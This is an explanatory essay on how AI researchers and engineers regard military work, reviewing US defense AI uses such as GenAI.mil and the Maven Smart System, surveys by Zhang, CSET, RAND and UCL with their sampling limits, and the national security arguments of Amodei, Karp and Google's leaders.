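# AI researchers' attitudes to military work and what they mean for defense AI

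## Military AI and the people who build it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and intelligence agencies. It includes software that drafts memos or searches drone footage, and weapons that choose what to attack. Armed forces increasingly buy advanced systems from civilian companies, so they depend on researchers and engineers who never joined the military. These people can object to a project, turn down a task, resign, or take a job elsewhere. It is unclear whether any of this limits what militaries can do. Opinion surveys alone are not enough to tell, because a few irreplaceable specialists may have a large effect on military work even if the wider workforce's dislike of it has none.

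Military work means doing research or engineering for armed forces or intelligence agencies, or supplying them with AI models, for uses ranging from logistics to weapons. Most public evidence about it comes from the United States and concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### Four kinds of use

Logistics and office work lie farthest from killing and have by far the most users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. By September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them more or less daily, with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more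 than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher official count.)

The supply services also use AI, for work such as routing, which kills nobody directly but helps ammunition arrive. Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency already runs nearly 200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Vincent (2026) described in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* how technical experts built the prototypes during the 2026 war with Iran, working beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment. The command's head, General Randall Reed, wants AI to help randomize supply routes that an enemy could otherwise predict, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026).

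In intelligence analysis, software searches drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted messages for things an analyst would want to see, and the analyst decides what they mean. Armed forces group this work with finding targets under the acronym ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). The grouping makes sense because a pattern used to pick out a person to watch can also be used to put that person on a target list. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) add in *Mind the Gap* that much of the raw material is civilian, and that data that companies collected to place advertisements can also serve as surveillance data.

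In targeting support, software proposes or ranks targets and a person approves the strike. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies. It grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 program that Google staff protested in 2018. The system combines sensor and intelligence feeds on one screen, where users can identify a target, weigh the options for hitting it and follow the result. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day.

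At such a pace, human approval may do little to prevent mistakes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, so "mistakes will be made." On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets. Accounts of the cause mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own investigation, so it remains unclear how much the software contributed to the error.

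Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. He also told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* is more favorable to the technology, crediting it with a faster "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it), but stresses that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, although this does not prove that AI caused the rise.

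A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Belfield wrote in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers did not generally work on such weapons, although the US government and the managers of several AI organizations wanted that to change.

These categories describe uses, and one product can serve several of them. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven began in intelligence and now also handles logistics, supply chain, readiness and budget data. An engineer who improves its database helps both the accountants and the people choosing targets, and cannot easily help only the accountants.

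### Who counts as an AI researcher

Several groups of people build these systems, and writers differ on which ones to count. Belfield's "AI community" includes graduate students, campaigners and some technology workers in general. Reis's *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) limits "AI workers" to researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories, which excludes people who label data or moderate content. The definition greatly affects the count, with the estimates of the AI talent pool that Belfield collected ranging from 22,400 to 300,000.

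Academics, frontier lab scientists and software engineers matter most for military work, and they have different kinds of leverage. Academics largely choose their own problems and can avoid the Pentagon by not applying for its grants, though that means forgoing large sums. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Their scientists are few and expensive to replace, and they mostly work on the model itself rather than any one customer's use of it. Software engineers at cloud and defense companies are far more numerous. They connect models to a customer's data and keep the service running, which puts them closer to how the models are used but also makes each of them easier to replace.

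Confusing these groups leads to bad inferences. A letter from a thousand professors shows very little about what Palantir's staff think. A survey of industry engineers may miss the handful of scientists whose departure would seriously hurt a frontier lab.

### From Pentagon grants to company models

From the 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, funded AI laboratories at universities such as MIT and Stanford. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) call the Pentagon "arguably the first major investor" in the field. The agency also funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the blog post *Why Internet Tech Employees Are Rebelling Against Military Contracts*, an engineer who worked on the ARPANET in Los Angeles recalls that the military paid, but the work "was research, not a battlefield system." Many researchers still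 rely on this distinction.

The Pentagon still funds AI research. It requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, and it provides 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding. But companies now spend far more on AI and hire the people who build it. Belfield cites pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists with little or no industry experience, which few universities or government laboratories could match.

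James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the September 2026 conference Harper covered that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. He said they used "homebrew" models from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. The 1.7 million people who have since used GenAI.mil work with company models. The Pentagon therefore relies on companies with many other customers for the best models, though it still has influence over universities through its grants.

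The department would like to rely on them less, at least for hardware. Mazol said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, and it has asked Congress to pay for government-owned centers that contractors would run, as Harper reported. Those centers would still need people who know how to train the models.

### The line between basic and applied research

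Basic research seeks knowledge without a product in mind, while applied research aims at a use. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, found that AI professionals were more willing to work on Pentagon-funded projects if the money went only to basic research. Widder and colleagues examined the Pentagon's funding calls to see whether they keep the two kinds of research separate.

The researchers started with 46,175 funding calls in the US government's grants database and kept those from the Pentagon, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable, grouped calls that recur from year to year, sorted the text by topic with a statistical model, and then read selected calls closely.

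Widder and colleagues found a good deal of overlap between basic and applied research in military grant calls. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, an award for basic research, invites "blue sky" proposals but requires that they relate to long-term national security needs. It also aims to train students for the defense workforce. An Army call on laser remote sensing, addressed to historically Black colleges, suggests support for "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. A program on networked battlefield devices pays for basic research and offers a path to additional applied funding. The Navy has asked for basic and applied work on AI in a single call. A professor who wants such a grant has good reason to frame the problem as the Pentagon does, and calling the research "basic" then leaves what Widder and colleagues call "moral wiggle room," a way to think of the work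 as unconnected to war.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* also tracks how the funding calls changed over time. Officials typically praised an existing method, added that it fails under realistic conditions, and offered money to fix the fault. The paper calls this the "one small problem" caveat. In 2017 and 2018 they were harsher on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. They complained of its "crippling fragility," and several calls forbade applicants to use it. After about 2020 officials described AI as inevitable, while still listing its faults. The neuroscience topic of the Vannevar Bush fellowship also shifted toward AI. In 2016 it covered brain-machine interfaces to help soldiers recover from brain injuries, and in later years it covered interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems.

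In 2010, DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could recognize actions, such as a person leaving a building, and send alerts about them. In 2019, one of its offices sought technologies that would give the US military "increased lethality."

Funding calls show what the Pentagon hoped to get, but not what the winners went on to do or whether any of their work reached a weapon. The paper says that studying the contracts would deepen its analysis. It also closely reads only a hand-picked set of calls, presents its results as indicative, and is openly critical of American militarism. A defender of the old distinction can reply that mentioning national security in a grant call does not turn a theorem into a weapon. That seems right, but the calls still show that a funder may have a military use in mind for research it labels "basic."

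The way the Pentagon divides its research and development money limits what academics could achieve by refusing it. In 2022, basic and applied research together received less than a tenth of that money, and basic research received about a third as much as applied research. If every professor turned down every basic research grant, most weapons development would continue, at least for some years.

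### Taking part without choosing to

Scientists who take a Pentagon grant know that the military is funding their work, but those who train a general-purpose model get no such notice that the military might use it. These models, also called foundation models, can do many tasks, such as writing, coding and describing images. This makes them dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. For example, the same model can summarize customer complaints or intelligence reports.

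An AI model can go from the laboratory to the army in a few steps. A company trains the model for all kinds of customers. The company or a contractor then installs it on a government network and may fine-tune it (train it further) on military data. None of these steps requires the consent of the scientist who improved the model's reasoning a year earlier.

Even the company that supplies a model may be unable to see what the military does with it on a classified network, which is closed to outsiders. Mazol said that the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, objected to his employer's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted: "Google affirms it can't veto usage." Engineers who don't work on frontier models can also be unaware of how the military uses their work. Hossam Nasr, formerly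 of Microsoft, says he did not know that his labor was contributing to military operations in Gaza, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

This kind of involvement changes what an objector can do, though it may not carry much blame, since few people hold the makers of spreadsheets responsible for what armies calculate with them. Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, partly because adversaries can study and attack a model that anyone can use. (The Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, which they cite as a warning, were not foundation models.) Had the Pentagon followed that advice, an objector at a frontier lab could have stayed off the military projects. The Pentagon adopted commercial models instead, so the objector has to get the employer to change its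 terms of sale or leave.

### Voice, exit and entry

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman gave these two responses their usual names, voice for protesting from inside and exit for leaving. For AI staff, it helps to add entry, the choice of whether to join an employer at all. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis argued for exit and entry, saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" and that they have power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around."

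Belfield explains that power in terms of bargaining, in which a side is stronger the more it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and the better it can withstand the harm to itself. AI staff were in a fairly strong position in 2020 by that measure. Their employers could not easily replace them, and a company like Google, which depends on the public for its business, had more to fear from bad publicity than Palantir did. But few of them belonged to unions, and nondisclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. Belfield also expected universities to produce more AI graduates, which would weaken the staff's position unless demand grew as fast.

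Voice, exit and entry can also undermine one another. A resignation makes the next threat to resign more credible, but it also removes an objector from the staff. If people with the same views stop applying, the employer's staff will object to military work less than before. In that case exit and entry only sort researchers between employers, and the total amount of military work may stay the same.

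Researchers' opinions can limit military use only if four things happen in turn. People who dislike the work have to act on it by signing, refusing, resigning or staying away. Their management has to give way, either by dropping a contract or by restricting use in the contract or the company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. Any restriction has to hold on networks that the company cannot inspect. Finally, the government has to accept the outcome, even though it could buy from a competitor, build its own system, or use its legal powers against the supplier.

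Belfield was more hopeful about employees' position. He described employees, management and government as three players who must all agree before widespread work on autonomous weapons can begin, which would give employees a veto. But that veto works only while the government cannot find willing employees elsewhere, and a single rival company may be enough to provide them.

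## What surveys of AI researchers and engineers show

Belfield's veto fails if the government can find enough willing employees. Between 2019 and 2024, four research teams surveyed AI researchers and engineers on questions that bear on how many would be willing. Their results seem to conflict. In one survey, 58 percent of researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while in another, more than three-quarters of AI professionals felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects.

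### The four surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest survey, sent in autumn 2019 to researchers around the world who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The team received 524 responses, a rate of 17 percent, and about 80 percent of respondents worked in academia. The team asked whether they supported or opposed researchers working on particular military applications. Of the 306 people asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 percent strongly opposed such work. Opposition to other military uses was weaker, especially to logistics software.

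CSET surveyed people in industry a few months later. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (the title quotes two respondents), searched LinkedIn for people who listed a skill such as machine learning or computer vision and who worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, or 4 percent. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and more of them did engineering than any other kind of work. The central question was how they generally felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered it, 38 percent felt positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

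The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, ran a much larger survey, of 1,178 software engineers, between December 2020 and April 2021, according to *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards 2022). Some worked at three large Silicon Valley companies, some worked at defense contractors, and the rest were graduates of universities with top-ranked computer science departments. RAND asked how comfortable they were with different ways the US military might use AI. The scenarios varied in how far they were from the battlefield, how destructive the action was and how closely humans supervised the software, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Only 1.1 percent of the people RAND invited took part, which implies more than 100,000 invitations.

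The largest and most recent of the four surveys is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analyzed responses came from only 4.3 percent of those invited. About 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and only a quarter worked in the United States.

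The UCL team also asked researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common category of answer was "malicious use", at 10.6 percent, and none of the top fifteen categories was specifically about war or weapons. The team filed one researcher's worry about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" under malicious use, which it defined as harm by criminals or members of the public. Military use therefore does not seem to have been most researchers' main worry in 2024, but someone who worries most about unemployment may still refuse to work on a missile.

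*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, describes a sense among AI researchers that technological developments are inevitable. That could matter for military work too, since people who think a technology will arrive whatever they do have less reason to quit a job over it.

### How 58 percent and 78 percent can both be right

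CSET has since rounded the neutral share in its survey up to 40 percent, so that 78 percent of its respondents count as positive or neutral. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' 58 percent, mainly because the two teams asked about different uses. CSET asked about a "Pentagon-funded AI project", which could be almost anything, including payroll software, while Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons. An engineer can be happy to take Pentagon money to predict hurricanes and still object to anyone in the field building a machine that decides by itself whom to kill.

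RAND's results are the best evidence that many people think this way, because the same respondents judged both kinds of use. CSET later compared the RAND survey with its own and reported that RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters and planning supply chains. They were also comfortable with using force to intercept unmanned weapons, which suggests that these engineers care more about whether a system kills people than about whether it uses force. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with lethal force without human supervision.

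Supervision affects respondents' attitudes even when people may die. Only about a third of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses in general. Their views on targeting support, where a human still makes the decision, are less certain. CSET says that this scenario, the closest to the Maven Smart System, also caused significant concern among RAND's respondents, though the 71 percent refers only to unsupervised force. Most AI researchers, by contrast, have never had to decide whether to build an autonomous weapon, which is the choice behind the most striking survey numbers.

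The surveys also covered different groups. Zhang and colleagues mostly heard from academics, many of them outside the United States and with no particular reason to feel loyal to the Pentagon. CSET's respondents all worked for companies in American cities, and just over half had worked for an organization that did Pentagon-funded work. Military experience also varies widely within industry. Edwards reports that almost 20 percent of the engineers RAND surveyed at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley.

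The wording of the questions matters too. Zhang and colleagues asked whether researchers should do the work at all, whereas CSET asked how respondents felt about doing it themselves. Someone can dislike a project personally but think others are entitled to take it on. Someone might also be willing to sign a ban on autonomous weapons, but work on such weapons if there were no ban and a rival country was building its own.

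The interpretation of CSET's survey depends a lot on the neutral answers. More than three-quarters of respondents were positive or neutral, but 63 percent were negative or neutral. People who have no strong feelings about "a Pentagon project" may be waiting to hear what the project is.

### The CSET experiment

Aiken and colleagues tested this by asking respondents to imagine that their employer was considering a bid for a Pentagon contract. They randomly gave each respondent one of five project descriptions. Two described using machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, either in the United States or together with allies. Two described augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, also with an American and an allied version. The fifth described back-office operations.

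Of those who read about American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project, compared with 81 percent of those who read the allied version and 42 percent of those who read about the American battlefield headset. Across all five groups, 64 percent were willing and 41 percent were very willing.

These groups were tiny. Only 19 people read about the American headset, so 42 percent means eight people, and one person changing their mind would move the result by about five points. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p in a sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 22 points either way. The experiment is therefore compatible with anywhere from 20 to 64 percent of such professionals being willing to work on the headset, so it doesn't establish whether a majority would.

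The gap between the projects is more certain. For the 21 people who read about American disaster relief, the margin of error is about 15 points. Combining the two margins gives a difference of 44 points, plus or minus about 27, though the formula is only approximate for groups this small. The true gap could be anywhere from 17 to 71 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Aiken and colleagues reached the same conclusion by pooling the American and allied versions. Average willingness was 0.9 points higher on their scale for humanitarian projects than for battlefield ones, a difference significant at the 99 percent level. Whether allies took part made no detectable difference.

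More surprisingly, AI professionals were less willing to work on back-office software than on disaster relief, by 0.6 points on average, even though office software is about as harmless as military work can be. They seem to want work that does some good, or is at least interesting, as well as to avoid doing harm. If avoiding harm were their only concern, the two should have scored about the same. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason to take on a Pentagon project, about 65 percent of the answers mentioned doing good, most often for the country, and 40 percent mentioned research and funding opportunities. When people chose from a list, "interesting problems" came first.

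The experiment compares weather prediction with augmented reality headsets, which differ in technology as well as purpose, and this weakens the comparison. Some respondents may have preferred the weather project because they find forecasting more appealing or know how to do it. A cleaner test would have described the same technology and changed only its use, for instance image recognition that finds either flood victims or enemy vehicles.

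None of the five descriptions involved a weapon or software that selects targets. The headset was the most warlike of the five, and fewer than half of the people who read about it were willing to work on it. Willingness to work on an autonomous weapon would probably be even lower, but CSET did not measure it.

The reasons people gave for avoiding Pentagon work are consistent with the experiment. Concern about causing harm appeared in 59 percent of open-ended answers, and discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work ranked first on a list of possible downsides. But respondents also complained about publication limits, security clearances and paperwork. People who already felt positive about Pentagon work picked under-resourced projects and clearance rules far more often than people who felt negative. Their objections are mostly practical, and the Pentagon could attract more of them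 by cutting bureaucracy.

Ethical assurances had a modest effect. Two-thirds of respondents knew nothing about the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. After a chance to read them, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, but nearly all of the others said they were more willing. Even among people who felt negative about Pentagon projects, 45 percent said that a non-combat application would make them more willing to take part.

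### The people who did not answer

All the margins of error above are valid only if the respondents are a random sample of the people the researchers wanted to study. Response rates were between 1 and 17 percent, so the results may have nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

In CSET's survey, only 4 percent of the people invited responded. Of those, 24 percent felt negative about military work, or about 1 percent of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 1 percent, if none of the nonrespondents feels negative, to about 97 percent, if all of them do.

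| Survey | Result | Sampling margin | Response rate | Possible range if nothing is assumed about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly oppose work on lethal autonomous weapons | ±6 points | 17% | 10% to 93% |
| Aiken and colleagues | 24% feel negative about Pentagon projects | ±7 points | 4% | 1% to 97% |
| RAND | 71% are uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force | ±3 points | 1.1% | 1% to over 99% |

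(The range for Zhang and colleagues treats the 306 people who got the weapons question as typical of all 524 respondents.)

RAND's survey has the smallest margin of sampling error because it received many responses. It also has the widest range of possible results, because 99 percent of those asked did not respond.

It is implausible that every nonrespondent feels negative about the Pentagon, but the extremes show how much of the final answer has to come from assumptions. If the people who didn't answer CSET's email were between half as likely and twice as likely to feel negative as those who did, the true share would lie between about 12 and 47 percent. The 140 answers barely affect this range, which is almost exactly the one assumed for the nonrespondents.

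The direction of the bias is unclear. The surveys exaggerate opposition if people with strong objections are especially keen to respond, but understate it if those people avoid a survey about working for the Pentagon.

RAND's survey in particular may understate engineers' opposition to military work. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* lists two Pentagon offices, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Office of Net Assessment, as the study's funders. Ryseff's recruitment plan, in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rise in employee activism at technology companies as a reason for the research. The invitation letter rightly told engineers that the Pentagon was paying for the study and would have access to the responses, though it promised to keep names confidential. An engineer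 who had just signed a petition against military contracts might well have deleted the letter anyway.

To check for this kind of bias, Aiken and colleagues sent some people an invitation that did not mention defense or security, and the response rate hardly changed. They tentatively concluded that AI professionals may just be reluctant to answer surveys of any kind. But each round of these trial invitations went to only 300 people, which at a response rate of 3 or 4 percent means about ten replies, too few to detect anything but a huge effect. Respondents also resembled the people contacted in location and size of employer, though Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that this cannot rule out a difference in attitudes. Zhang and colleagues likewise compared respondents with nonrespondents, but people with similar backgrounds can still have different opinions of the military.

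It is unclear how many people CSET invited. CSET originally reported 160 responses, a response rate of 4 percent and survey dates in spring 2020. In its later comparison with RAND, it reported 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, and dated the survey to 2019. CSET gives no reason for the change. A rate of 1.4 percent would mean that it invited about 11,700 people, nearly three times as many as it first reported. At that rate, the share of those invited who feel negative could be anywhere from 0.3 to 99 percent.

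Nonresponse is less of a problem for comparisons between uses. CSET randomly assigned its descriptions among the people who answered, so the gap between disaster relief and the battlefield headset cannot come from different kinds of people reading each one. The gap would vanish across the whole profession only if the majority who didn't respond were almost indifferent to what their work is for, or preferred the battlefield use. That is hard to believe, especially since Zhang and colleagues and RAND found the same pattern in other populations. The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI staff care about end use, but they don't reliably show how many would refuse any particular project.

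### What people say they would do

Opposition to an application matters more to employers if people would act on it, so Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own organization decided to work on it. For lethal autonomous weapons, 55 percent of everyone asked said they would avoid the project, 45 percent said they would sign a petition, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign.

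The 31 percent includes people who would only threaten to leave, which is much easier than resigning. Any AI laboratory that lost nearly a third of its researchers would be in serious trouble, but the figure doesn't show that this many would leave. At least 58 percent of respondents opposed the work, so at most about half of the opponents chose this option. Respondents were also answering a hypothetical question about a project that most academic departments would never propose, and they didn't have to consider a mortgage or a work visa.

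CSET's respondents were much less combative. Aiken and colleagues offered a similar list of actions but added supportive ones, and they asked everyone the question. The most common response to the employer's bid was to express interest in joining the project (36 percent), followed by doing nothing (24 percent) and avoiding the project (20 percent). Very few considered resigning, or protesting or speaking out against the bid in public. In the battlefield groups, the most common choice was to avoid the project, and some would also have raised concerns with a superior.

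The results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because this survey asked about milder projects and included favorable responses in its list. Still, avoiding the work was the most common form of opposition in both surveys. It is the quietest form of refusal and the easiest for an employer to accommodate, because a manager can give the task to someone else. In a large company with plenty of willing engineers, a fifth of the staff could avoid a project without delaying it.

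CSET's survey asked about willingness to work on projects, while RAND's asked about comfort. Willingness is closer to behavior than comfort is, but it is still a prediction that people make about themselves, so CSET goes too far in arguing that its survey assessed behavior and RAND's assessed attitudes. CSET also asked 72 respondents whether concerns about working with the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions. The decisions most often affected were about where to work or which projects to take on. This suggests that objectors mostly express their views through the jobs and projects they join or leave, and these choices are much harder to see than a petition.

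Some people would not refuse military work because they would not know that the military was funding it. Only 17 percent of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects, and at most another 31 percent knew more than half of the time. By CSET's count, 63 percent worked for companies that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Forty-six percent of respondents said their input mattered to company decisions about funding, while 35 percent said it did not.

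People who said they had worked for an employer with Pentagon funding were more positive about such work, particularly if they had taken part in it themselves. Experience may have reassured them, or people who would have hated the work may never have taken it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. But views did not differ according to whether federal records showed a contract at a person's current employer, so working at a company with a military project, perhaps without knowing about it, does not seem to change people's views by itself.

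### Has opinion changed since 2019?

In 2020, 24 percent of CSET's respondents felt negative about Pentagon projects. By early 2021, about a third of RAND's Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The nine-point difference doesn't show that opposition rose, because the CSET figure is about any project with Pentagon money, not just lethal uses.

Adding older or newer surveys doesn't help. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which 59 percent of American technology workers agreed that technology companies should work with the government on military projects. The poll covered technology workers in general, and the pollsters published little about their methods. The 2024 UCL survey included a question on government funding for military AI, which is a different matter from what researchers would agree to build. The UCL team took some of its other questions from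 surveys of the British public, which allows comparisons between researchers and the public but not with researchers in 2019.

Most of the 2026 surveys cover people other than AI researchers and engineers. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports on policymakers, military planners and technical experts who work on national security. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) covers a February poll of 1,976 American adults, 79 percent of whom said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. If AI staff share this view, their dislike of unsupervised weapons is not peculiar to Silicon Valley, but a poll of the public cannot show how engineers feel about their own jobs.

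No survey of AI staff from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked about military work. The available numbers therefore predate GenAI.mil, the arrival of frontier models on classified networks and the war with Iran. They are also very weak evidence about frontier labs, because Zhang and colleagues mostly surveyed academics, and CSET and RAND surveyed engineers at a wide range of companies, in years when today's frontier labs were much smaller or did not exist.

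No team has asked the same population the same question about military work twice, so nobody has measured a shift in attitudes. Even an exact repeat of CSET's survey would detect only a large shift. With 140 answers each time, the share who feel negative would have to move by about ten percentage points before the change could be distinguished from sampling error, and a change in who replied could produce that by itself. Zhang and colleagues called for panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly. A panel of a few hundred staff at the main AI companies would show whether individuals change their minds or whether objectors leave and more willing people replace them.

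## The national security argument and whom it persuades

Engineers who dislike military work are often told that they should do it anyway because rival states will build military AI whatever engineers in California or London decide, and democracies must not fall behind. They are also told that armed forces need their help because the best engineers work for private companies. Most engineers in the RAND survey already agreed that the rivals are dangerous, but few of the objectors in CSET's survey said that a greater threat would make them more willing to work for the Pentagon.

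### From rival armies to the individual engineer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that falling behind in AI would be a disaster. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," and that if one country's military controlled it and no other country had an equivalent, the others could hardly defend themselves. He later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that, of 100 million virtual geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. He added that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II.

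Amodei worries most about China, which he ranks second only to the United States in AI and which already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He also thinks a lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps design the next, so a country that fell behind might never catch up.

Nuclear weapons already deter conquest, but Amodei argues that AI might weaken that deterrence by finding nuclear submarines or disabling the satellites that detect launches. He also doesn't think countries can count on inventing defenses later, because drones and cyberdefenses would need comparably powerful AI to work.

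In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska complain that the state has left the next wave of major inventions to private companies, while Silicon Valley has spent its talent on advertising, shopping and social media. They conclude that Silicon Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the nation. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, which opens with the claim that Silicon Valley could not have succeeded without the United States and so owes it a "moral debt." The post drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026), from critics as well as admirers.

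The weakest part of the argument is the step from what the country needs to what an individual engineer has a duty to do. A country also needs surgeons, but nobody blames an engineer for not becoming one. And an engineer who does have a duty to the country could fulfill it by working on medicine, another field in which Karp and Zamiska say the government has stopped innovating. Amodei makes the more modest claim that AI companies should supply democratic governments, which leaves individual engineers free to work on something else.

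### What companies have said since 2018

In 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, Google announced that it "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems." Other large companies disagreed, as Aiken and colleagues recount. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract that year because the people who defend the United States needed the support and because Microsoft could take part in the debate about using new technology responsibly. Jeff Bezos of Amazon warned that "this country is in trouble" if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon.

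Google later accepted the national security argument. In February 2025, when the company dropped its pledge against weapons, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika wrote on its blog that democracies should lead in AI development. They added that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In 2019, however, Hassabis had encouraged researchers to "vote with their feet."

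A year later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He said Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where they helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

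Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir have favored military work all along, so the main changes since 2018 are Google's reversal and the arrival of frontier labs such as Anthropic. The reasons executives give have also shifted a little. Smith in 2018 and Karp in 2020 spoke of supporting the people who serve in the military, while Hassabis and Amodei speak of competition between political systems. All of these executives were also addressing governments and customers, so their statements are weak evidence of what their engineers believe.

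### Deterrence, protection and duty

People who make the national security argument often conflate three reasons for military work: deterring rivals, protecting soldiers and civilians, and serving an elected government. These reasons justify different projects.

The argument from deterrence depends on what rivals do. Amodei thinks democracies can ultimately answer threats from autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily." This is a good reason to build what China has or will soon have, though it would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped building it. It gives little support for using AI against opponents who have none, such as the militants the United States has fought in Somalia.

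Protecting people would be a reason to do military work even without a rival. Karp wrote in 2020 that if the country asks people to put themselves in harm's way, "we have a duty to give them what they need." The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit promises that experimental drones will "put fewer people in the line of fire." This argument depends on the technology working. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objects that many claims about its effectiveness remain untested, and that AI errors can lead forces to mistake civilians for targets and miss real threats. Someone who takes military work to protect people should want to see test results and refuse to build a system that fails. Amodei reasons this way about fully autonomous weapons. He says current models are too unreliable to power them, and that supplying models for that purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk.

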